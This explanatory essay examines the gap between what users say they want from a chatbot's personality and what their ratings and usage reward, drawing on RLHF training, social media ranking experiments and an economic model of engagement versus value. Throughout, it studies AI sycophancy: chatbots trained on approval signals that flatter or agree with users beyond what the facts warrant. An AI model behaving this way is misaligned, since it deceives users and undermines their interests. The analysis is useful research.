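# When What Users Say They Want from a Chatbot's Personality Differs from What They Use

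## Ways of finding out what personality users want

A chatbot's default personality is the tone and manner it has when the user hasn't asked for a particular one, including how warm it is, how much it praises, and how readily it tells people they are wrong. Companies shape this personality in training, partly by trying to work out what users want. They have two broad kinds of evidence: what people say they want in surveys and written requests, and records of how people use the product, including which replies they liked and whether they came back. The two often disagree, most awkwardly over flattery.

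A hypothetical user, Ruth, has a chatbot look over her job applications. In the settings she has written "no praise, be blunt". When the chatbot praises a draft anyway, she tends to rate that reply higher than the blunt ones, and she opens the chatbot more often in weeks when it praises her more. A company that looked only at her settings would make the chatbot curt with her, while one that looked only at her ratings and visits would make it effusive.

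### How a chatbot gets its default personality

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. They train it further on example replies, written by people or existing models, to show it what a good answer looks like. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

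Developers normally use several scores of this kind, called reward signals, to measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People cannot score every reply, so developers often train a separate preference model on human judgements to predict which reply people would prefer. The developer also decides how much each signal counts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. They then trained versions of a model with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on a third signal, a prediction of whether real users would put a heart on the reply.

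Even a small weight on user approval can matter a lot for tone. Suppose a developer adds up the weighted scores, and the model has written Ruth two replies that are equally correct and equally safe, but one opens with a compliment. Only the approval scores can then differ, so even a weight of a tenth on approval determines which reply the model learns to write more often.

Training a chatbot for one optional personality can also unintentionally change how it replies without that option. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward signal built for it happened to favour replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy setting, but during training the creatures also became more common in replies without it, by nearly the same proportion. Mentions of goblins are fairly harmless,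 but a reward for compliments could plausibly spread in the same way, so a developer who trains a flattering option cannot assume that the flattery will be limited to users who choose it.

Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users the new version and compare those users' behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI says the signals it looks at include thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Companies can therefore use evidence about what users like twice, as a reward in training and again when deciding whether to release the model. If that evidence is biased towards flattery, using it again before release will not catch the flattery it rewarded in training.

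### The signals a developer can collect

| Signal | When the user gives it | What it costs the user | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | When the company asks, often away from any real task | A little time and thought | Wording; a wish to sound sensible; low response |
| Written instructions | Before a conversation, in the settings, or partway through one | Finding the setting and putting a wish into words | Most people write none; old instructions stay in force after the wish has changed |
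| Thumbs up or down | Right after a reply | One tap | Few people bother, and mostly when something delighted or annoyed them |
| Side-by-side votes | After reading two replies to the same prompt | Reading a second reply | Differences stand out that nobody would notice in a single reply; some voters are testing the model, not using it |
| Stated intention to return | At the end of a session or study | One answer | Politeness; poor forecasts of one's own behaviour |
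| Actual return or time spent | Over the following days or weeks | The time itself, but no extra effort | Habit, defaults and lack of alternatives; confusing answers can also take up time |

The last row, which developers call engagement, covers messages sent, time spent, and whether users return the next day or week. It is by far the most plentiful signal. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reports that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observing behaviour. This is a practical reason to rely on behaviour, whether or not it is the better evidence.

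Explicit feedback, such as thumbs and hearts, is rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback on a chatbot that one academic medical center built into its health records. The users who do respond are also unrepresentative. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), they respond because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. The paper cites one deployed system where raw feedback put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The hearts at Meta are biased in the other direction. They cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a chat warmly, so a model trained on hearts will learn a good deal from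 friendly goodbyes.

Social media companies have faced these problems for longer, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff from seven platforms learned. One advantage of surveys is that the company can pick respondents at random, whereas a small group of heavy users tends to dominate the clicks. But answers depend on the wording. People can respond quite differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and on a five-point scale it is hard to get them to answer anything except 4 or 5.

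Settings have a different weakness. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users change them, apart from choosing whom to follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide "like" counts. Only 0.72% of people switched it on, but when Meta made hiding the default, 35% left it on. Ruth is unusual in having written an instruction at all. When other users leave the default unchanged, a developer can infer very little about whether they approve of it.

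Side-by-side votes record a direct choice between two replies, but that choice depends a lot on who is voting and why. Many such votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website that shows people answers from two anonymous models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that its visitors come to evaluate models. Their conversations are shorter than those in a log of everyday use and include more odd and ill-defined tasks. The format can matter too. Psychologists have repeatedly found preference reversals, in which people favour one option when asked one way and its rival when asked another. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews the research. Ruth, for example, might not miss compliments until she saw a reply with one next to a reply without one.

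Stated intentions can be a poor guide to behavior, as in one example from savings research. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

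A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a direct request. A revealed preference is what can be inferred from their choices, such as which reply they pick or which product they return to. A reflective preference is what they would endorse after informed, unhurried thought about their own choices, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that means. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes following stated preferences as "do as I say, not as I do". It describes following deep preferences, which are closely related to reflective ones, as "do as I ought to, not as I say or do". Deep preferences are the hardest to find out.

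Beshears and colleagues argue that what people say about their own goals deserves some weight, although economists have traditionally trusted choices more because choices have consequences. They think choices mix what people want with inattention, inertia and error. At four firms they discuss, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, and between 86% and 96% when the firm enrolled them automatically. The employees' preferences probably didn't differ that much. Similarly, using a chatbot for a year without changing its personality reveals little about what personality the user wants.

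A thumbs-up is hard to classify as either a revealed or a stated preference. The term "revealed" properly covers only immediate, actual choices, as *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* uses it. A user who taps a thumbs-up hasn't made such a choice, because there was no second reply to choose from and the user gives nothing up. The tap is also a poor statement of preference, because the user doesn't say what they liked. Ruth may be thanking the chatbot for the compliment, or for spotting that she had misspelled the employer's name.

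Users who say they intend to return to a chatbot are predicting what they will do, which may differ from what they want. According to a figure cited by Beshears and colleagues, 70% of American smokers say they want to quit. A smoker who says "I'll probably smoke tomorrow" has not expressed a wish to smoke, and Ruth could likewise expect to open the chatbot tomorrow while wishing she relied on it less. Researchers who count intentions as behaviour, or thumbs ratings as considered opinions, claim more than they measured.

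### When praise becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or their interests warrant. It is hard to decide how much is warranted. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for praise. It scores how much praise a reply contains, P, and estimates how much the situation warrants, W, which rises as the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that person. Excess praise is max(0, P − W), so too little praise never counts as sycophancy. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who has done the same. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-praised in 1.3% of its answers on economics questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to limit praise.

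Ruth's instruction is stricter than this definition because it also rules out deserved praise. If the chatbot truthfully tells her that her opening paragraph is excellent, it has disobeyed her without being sycophantic. It could also be sycophantic without praising her, by agreeing that a weak application is ready to send.

According to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), warm behaviour such as politeness, empathy and sincere agreement becomes sycophantic only when it crowds out independent judgement or a needed correction. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94.3% agreed sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts did not fully agree on which behaviours are sycophantic. Most would include flattery, but they split over softened feedback and a reassuring tone. This disagreement also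 affects published scores. One benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, and another ranked it the least.

### Four disagreements that get run together

The claim that users say one thing and do another can mean several things, and they call for different responses.

A user's general wish can conflict with a particular choice. Someone may sincerely dislike the idea of a chatbot that always praises her and still enjoy each compliment. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, seem to have found something similar. They note that people in an international survey about AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Yet participants in their own experiments found an assistant instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the alternatives. The survey and the experiments involved different people,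 however, so the contrast cannot show that anyone contradicted themselves.

The conflict can also be between what one person wants at different times. Beshears and colleagues give an example that fits Ruth. Suppose blunt criticism causes her 4 units of discomfort when she reads it and brings 6 units of benefit later, through a better application. Ruth is present-biased, meaning she counts anything that is not happening now at half its value. On Sunday, when she plans her week, both the discomfort and the benefit lie ahead, so bluntness is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1, and she writes "be blunt" in the settings. On Wednesday, with the draft open, the discomfort is immediate, so bluntness is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1, and she would rather have the compliment. Her tastes have not changed, and a developer cannot tell from her choices alone whether to follow Sunday's preference or Wednesday's.

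One proposal is to ask users later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person, looking back, still supports the way things went. The answer depends on when the person is asked. Ruth might resent the bluntness after a week and be grateful for it after a year. Asking later would at least help explain her ratings. If present bias is the cause, the praising replies should lose their lead when she rates them again a month later. If she still likes them best, the conflict is between her general wish and her taste in particular replies.

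Users also disagree with each other. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found a divide between users who like a friendly, conversational chatbot and users who want one that just delivers facts; some enjoyed its "sassy" replies and others found them rude. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), the source of the survey result on truthfulness, found that people mean conflicting things even by that word, and that they openly disagree about how human-like a model should be. Averaging across users can make such disagreements look like inconsistency. Suppose that 70 of 100 users want bluntness and never rate replies, while the other 30 love praise and rate replies all the time. The survey will show a preference for bluntness and the thumbs ratings will show a preference for praise, even though no individual user is inconsistent. Offering a choice of personalities would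 serve these users well, but it would do much less for Ruth, who has already made her choice and keeps rating against it.

Finally, any of these signals can fail to reflect what is good for the person. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or heavily discount the future. People who have had little may also learn not to want more. Someone who has only ever received flattering feedback may not think to ask for anything better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the question users are asked often isn't the one that matters. For example, they might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should build it. Ruth's welfare depends on things outside the chat log, such as whether her applications improve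 and whether she gets interviews. Following her own instruction could even harm her, if blunt reviews upset her so much that she stopped applying.

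## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and by what users say they value

Social media companies have run very large experiments on the conflict between what people use and what they say they want. Most change the order of posts in a feed and measure what users do, what they say, or both.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

A large platform has more posts than anyone could look through, so software selects and ranks them. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes how Facebook does this for video. The system gathers candidate videos, partly based on what the person watched recently, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 1,000. Other models then predict how likely the person is to engage with each video, and the system uses those predictions to rank the videos.

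The models predict several actions at once. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of these predictions, though platforms often add hundreds of other terms. If p₁ is the predicted chance that someone will like a post, p₂ the chance that they will reply to it, and so on, then

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. The company chooses the weights, w₁, w₂ and the rest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X, formerly Twitter, weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.027 = 0.127. An infuriating political post with a 2% chance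 of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it goes above the photo even though the user is five times less likely to like it.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that several companies have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent substantially less time on the platform throughout. In 2020 experiments, switching users to a chronological feed reduced their time by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

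A chronological feed isn't obviously what users want, either. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked report on a 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped, and people hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is about as clear a complaint as a feed allows, so in this case the users' complaints and their use both favoured the ranked feed. (Facebook made more money from the unranked one, oddly enough.)

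### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the posts the ranking algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, they used an online crowd-working site to recruit 806 adults in the United States who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

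Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these roughly twenty tweets, shown in random order. They reported what emotions the tweet's author expressed and what they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

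The chronological feed was a good comparison because it showed tweets from accounts the person had chosen to follow. If someone follows angry people, both feeds will contain angry tweets, so only the difference between the feeds can be blamed on the algorithm.

The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological |
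|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
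| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most here. People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection over all tweets, but they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets. Engagement and stated preference therefore did conflict, but mainly over political tweets, and the audit doesn't show that people dislike engagement-ranked feeds in general. It also didn't measure how its participants used Twitter. Milli and colleagues rely on Twitter's own experiments, on other users, for the claim that the ranked feed increases time spent.

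The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. With this feed, there was less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than with the engagement-ranked feed, both among the people who wrote the tweets and among those who read them. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile.

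The simulated feed was calmer, as people had asked, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. One explanation is that political loyalty is more deliberate than loyalty to a racial or religious group, so asking people to stop and think doesn't weaken it.

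This drawback may also be partly avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed showed much less hostile content and no longer favoured the user's own side. Users lost nothing they had asked for, because the change only chose among tweets they had rated equally.

The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Nobody used the new feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would come back to it.

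### Why people engage with what they say they don't value

Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause of a similar gap on X. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 Americans and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or personal achievement. They compared these with the values each participant said they held.

Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm moved up from that pool correlated negatively with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

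Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched the user's values, but replies did not. Among Democrats, replies went slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values, which makes sense if people often reply to argue. If so, an algorithm that weights replies heavily will show users more posts to argue with. The evidence for this effect is thin. Replies were 6.8% of engagement, and the analysis had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, so it probably rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test it.

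If they are right, the problem is more the particular choice of weights than the use of behaviour as evidence. Likes and reposts are behaviour too, and they agreed with what people said they valued. Platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together thought that effortful, intentional actions, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, better predicted whether a user would keep coming back.

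### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook tried using users' judgements to rank a live feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to answer "bad for the world" for posts that had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way, and moved those posts down the feed.

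The first version reduced the amount of objectionable content. It also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. According to an internal summary, the results were otherwise good, but the fall in sessions "motivated us to try a different approach". In the second version, the team demoted more posts but demoted each less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved that version. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

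Facebook used the survey to choose which posts to demote and the session count to limit how far it demoted them. Many companies that say they combine the two kinds of evidence probably do something similar. When they do, a drop in engagement can block a change that survey answers support.

The survey question was an odd choice for this purpose because it didn't ask what people wanted to see. Someone can think a post is bad for the world and still want to read it. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform can try out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". So when a company says that users asked for a change, it helps to know how many questions it tried first.

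### When a longer trial reverses the result

The fall in sessions might not have lasted. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. In several longer trials, the final result was the opposite of the early one.

In the clearest example, Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, those that a model expected them to rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. These users were more satisfied but visited less. Facebook's analysts suspected that satisfaction would eventually increase use, so they continued the trial for a year. In their account, which *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes, use gradually recovered and finally exceeded that of people who got the normal number of notifications.

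A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that cutting notifications immediately reduces visits by 3 a month. As people find the app less annoying, they eventually add back 4 visits a month, with half of the remaining gain arriving each month. The net change after t months is −3 + 4(1 − 2⁻ᵗ). After two weeks that is about −1.8, so a company that ended its test then would conclude that users preferred more notifications. The net change reaches zero after two months and almost +1 after a year.

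The one-month figure is realistic for feeds. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that ranking changes take about a month to produce half their long-run effect on the number of daily users.

Effects on use also reversed over time in two other cases. Facebook kept one group of users on a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

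Instagram has had similar but milder results. Meta (2022) reported that it had substantially reduced notifications there without any decline in engagement, by sending them only when they changed what people did. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that sent fewer, more varied notifications, and people clicked on a larger share of them.

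In the notification trial, what users said after a few weeks predicted their behaviour after a year better than their early behaviour did. That is a strong reason to take surveys seriously, even for a company that cares only about use. But it doesn't show that stated and revealed preferences always agree in the end. The losses from chronological feeds lasted as long as anyone measured them. Companies also choose which experiments to write about, and they like to report that people were less annoyed and used the product more. And people can keep using something more while valuing it less, so a longer trial would only make the gap clearer in those cases.

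### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube changed its main measure twice, each time because the old one rewarded the wrong videos. It first relied on clicks. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another, but finds only people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each of those clicks counted as a success. In 2012 the company added viewing time, and it kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%.

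Viewing time was also a flawed measure, because people watched videos they later regretted. A YouTube executive describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and to say why. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five stars. Most viewers never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

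YouTube still uses clicks, viewing time, shares and likes in its recommendations, alongside the surveys. It doesn't always recommend videos that viewers rate highly, because viewers can be sincerely pleased with something false. For example, YouTube says it doesn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if someone is very satisfied with it. For news and information, it uses human evaluators to judge accuracy and authority, and their judgements can override everything viewers say or do. These judgements are a third standard, separate from both stated and revealed preference.

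### What it takes to rank by survey

By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using predicted survey answers. These were mostly very large companies, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the use of surveys in recommendation was "far from pervasive".

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed on average across billions of posts, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person wants a particular post. Accuracy can also vary by topic, with the same model working well for posts about cats but badly for posts about politics.

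Two recent live experiments at Meta show what companies can do with answers this sparse. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes the first, in which randomly chosen viewers of short videos were asked a single question about how well the video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb flagged a video as a match for someone's true interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63.2% of the time. When Meta used the model to rank videos in a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

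Stated preference and use moved in the same direction here, which is encouraging, but the survey was not fully independent of behaviour. The new model takes the main system's existing predictions of behaviour as inputs and learns from the survey answers how to combine them. Its predictions for two people who behave identically will be much the same, even if one of them wishes she behaved differently.

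The other experiment, reported in *Retentive Relevance* by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions, using roughly 200,000 answers from 18 countries. Some users said whether a video matched their interests, some whether it was worth their time, and some how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

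Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to the winning question to re-rank a live feed for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by a barely detectable 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. They acknowledge that a two-week test cannot establish long-run value for users.

A company that judges survey questions by how well they predict next-day use would drop "Was this video worth your time?", even though it is much closer to what people mean by value than "Will you come back?" The company could still truthfully say that it listened to users, but its surveys would mostly help it forecast engagement better.

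Survey non-response is hard to correct fully. Meta's researchers give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, based on characteristics such as age, region, activity and time on the platform. This works only for differences the company has recorded. If people skip the survey because they are fed up with the app, but otherwise look like everyone else, the correction will miss them. Correcting for non-response can still be worthwhile. In *USM* (2024), ranking with bias-corrected survey predictions cut reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% on a live platform.

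Companies can also learn from negative feedback. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when the company trained a model on signals such as clicking the X on a post and used it in ranking, the share of posts people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Negative signals can contradict positive ones, as when users like a post and then ask to see less content like it (Meta, 2022).

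Broader questions are the hardest to use. Asking people whether they are satisfied with the whole platform, or with their lives, comes closer to what matters, but changes in ranking barely change the answers. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect on measures such as well-being below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being. Only the largest platforms can detect effects that small, so smaller ones have to rely on questions about single posts.

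### From choosing posts to writing replies

Several of these problems apply to chatbots almost unchanged. A developer who counts messages can make the same mistake that X may have made with replies. Ruth, the job applicant who asked for bluntness, sends more messages when the chatbot keeps misreading her CV than when it gets everything right the first time. Short tests could also mislead, because a blunt chatbot might lose some of her visits in the first fortnight and regain them once her applications improved. The notification trial makes that plausible, but it remains a guess until someone runs a long enough chatbot trial.

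A feed, however, can only select from what people have already posted. The simulated feed in the Twitter audit, for example, couldn't show people civil posts from their opponents if the pool had none. A chatbot writes its reply from scratch, so it doesn't have to choose between severe criticism and a friendly tone when it responds to Ruth. But it can also flatter her more personally, by praising the paragraph she wrote this morning, while a ranking algorithm can at most find her an agreeable post that a stranger wrote for a general audience.

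Platforms can also learn from many people's reactions to the same post, which chatbot developers mostly can't do with a reply. Facebook found in 2020 that comments tended to be of much higher quality when people from across the political spectrum engaged with them. When choosing which fact-checking notes to display, Twitter similarly favoured those that people who usually disagree both found helpful. YouTube's evaluators can judge a video once, and the result applies to every viewer. A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so the developer can't compare different readers' judgements of it and has to generalise from reactions to other replies.

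The largest difference is that chatbot users can explain what they want. A like on a feed leaves the platform to guess what the person liked, as does a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply. Participants in the workshop thought that generative AI might eventually let people describe the feed they wanted in ordinary language, but they doubted that many would write whole sentences when so few used simple buttons. Chatbot users already write sentences, so Ruth can say "be blunt about the structure, but go easy on my spelling", and the chatbot can do it in the next reply without a survey or retraining.

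This removes much of the guesswork about what she is asking for, but it doesn't make people ask for things that are good for them or for anyone else. When participants in the Twitter audit could choose their tweets, they chose fewer angry ones but also fewer from political opponents. Chatbot users who can describe any personality they like may similarly ask for one that agrees with them.

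## A mathematical model of using something more while valuing it less

A company that cares only about its users' welfare could still end up with a flattering chatbot that none of them asked for, if it assumes that the more people use a product, the better it is for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model what happens when that assumption is wrong. They had feeds in mind, but their model also fits a chatbot if each exchange (a message and its reply) counts as one item.

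### How a session continues or ends

The model splits the user into a deliberating part, which has goals and looks ahead, and an impulsive part, which reacts only to the latest item. Four numbers matter:

- v is the average value of an exchange to the deliberating part.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that the user still has something to gain from another. The paper calls this the content's span.
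- p is the chance that an exchange appeals to the impulsive part. The paper calls this moreishness, as with crisps.

If an exchange appeals to the user's impulsive part, the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the user deliberates and leaves once there is nothing more to gain. The user also deliberates before opening the app, and opens it only if they expect a net benefit after accounting for the time they will waste on impulse.

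A session therefore has two phases. While the user still has something to gain, each exchange is worth v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1−q) exchanges on average. After that, only impulse keeps the user there, for another p/(1−p) exchanges on average, and each of those loses W. Adding the phases together gives

engagement = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away and engagement is zero.

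Raising either p or q makes sessions longer. Raising p also makes them less valuable, while raising q makes them more valuable if v is greater than W. The engagement formula doesn't include v, so a company that watches only session lengths won't notice v falling until it is so low that users stop coming.

### A candid assistant and a flattering one

Suppose Ruth, the job applicant, could use either of two assistants. The candid one gives her 3 units of value per exchange over 4 exchanges, and the flattering one gives her 1 unit per exchange over 10. Each exchange takes time that she values at 1 unit. Her net value is 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 from the candid assistant and 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 from the flattering one. A company that chooses based on engagement picks the flattering assistant because she has 10 exchanges with it and only 4 with the candid one.

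This can happen without any impulsive behaviour. With p = 0 for both assistants, q = 0.75 gives 4 exchanges and q = 0.9 gives 10. The flattering assistant takes longer to provide less help, perhaps because it surrounds each correction with compliments.

Impulse could produce the same totals. Suppose Ruth gets 2.5 units from each of the first 4 exchanges, and then stays for 6 more because she likes the praise. She has again received 10 units of value in 10 exchanges, for a net value of zero. The average session length is the same in both cases, but shorter answers would help in the first and a reminder to take a break would help in the second. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when the most engaging option isn't the best one for the user, at least one of these explanations must apply. The most engaging option is more moreish than the best one, or it has a longer span and gives less value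 per item, or both.

We can see when engagement ranks the two assistants correctly by varying only the flattering assistant's value per exchange. The candid assistant stays at 4 exchanges and a net value of 8.

| Flattering assistant's value per exchange | Exchanges | Net value to Ruth | Assistant with more engagement | Better assistant for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 (she would lose 1 unit, so she stays away) | 0 | Candid | Candid |
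| 1 | 10 | 0 | Flattering | Candid |
| 1.5 | 10 | 5 | Flattering | Candid |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Flattering | Flattering |

The two assistants are equally good for her at 1.8. Judging the assistants by engagement therefore gives the wrong answer from 1 up to 1.8, where the flattering assistant is good enough to keep using but worse for her than the other one.

The paper gives a limit on how much users can lose when a company chooses by engagement. If nothing is moreish, and every option's value per item is within β of some middle figure, the loss is at most 2β times the length of the best session. Here the values are 1 and 3, so β is 1 and the limit is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, which is what Ruth loses. If the values were 2.9 and 3.1, and the best session were still 4 exchanges, she could lose at most 0.8. Engagement is a reasonable guide when the options are about equally useful and none of them is very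 moreish.

If the company made the candid assistant more moreish and changed nothing else, its sessions would grow from 4 exchanges to 12 while their value fell from 8 to 0. Any further increase would make Ruth quit, so the company's main measure would improve steadily and then collapse. But some moreishness can be good for users if it comes with better replies. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 3 to 3.5, the value of a session would rise from 8 to 9.

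Ruth could try to correct the company's choice by staying away from the flattering assistant. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users whose deliberating part decides whether to start a session and whose impulsive part decides how long it lasts. If her sessions last 10 exchanges with the flattering assistant and 4 with the candid one, the candid one produces more engagement only if she always accepts it and turns down the flattering one more than 60% of the time. She would have to do this even though she had already asked for candor in the settings.

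### Inferring the mental state behind a choice

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a fictional smart pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she has been buying only small bags. The pantry replaces them with large bags. She finishes those, so it orders more, which leaves her worse off even though it predicted her eating correctly.

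More records of her eating wouldn't fix this, because they would only improve the prediction. The designers need to work backwards from what she eats to what she wants, which the paper calls inversion and compares to sonar. A submarine crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn echo times into distances, and a chatbot developer would likewise need a theory of how wants produce behaviour.

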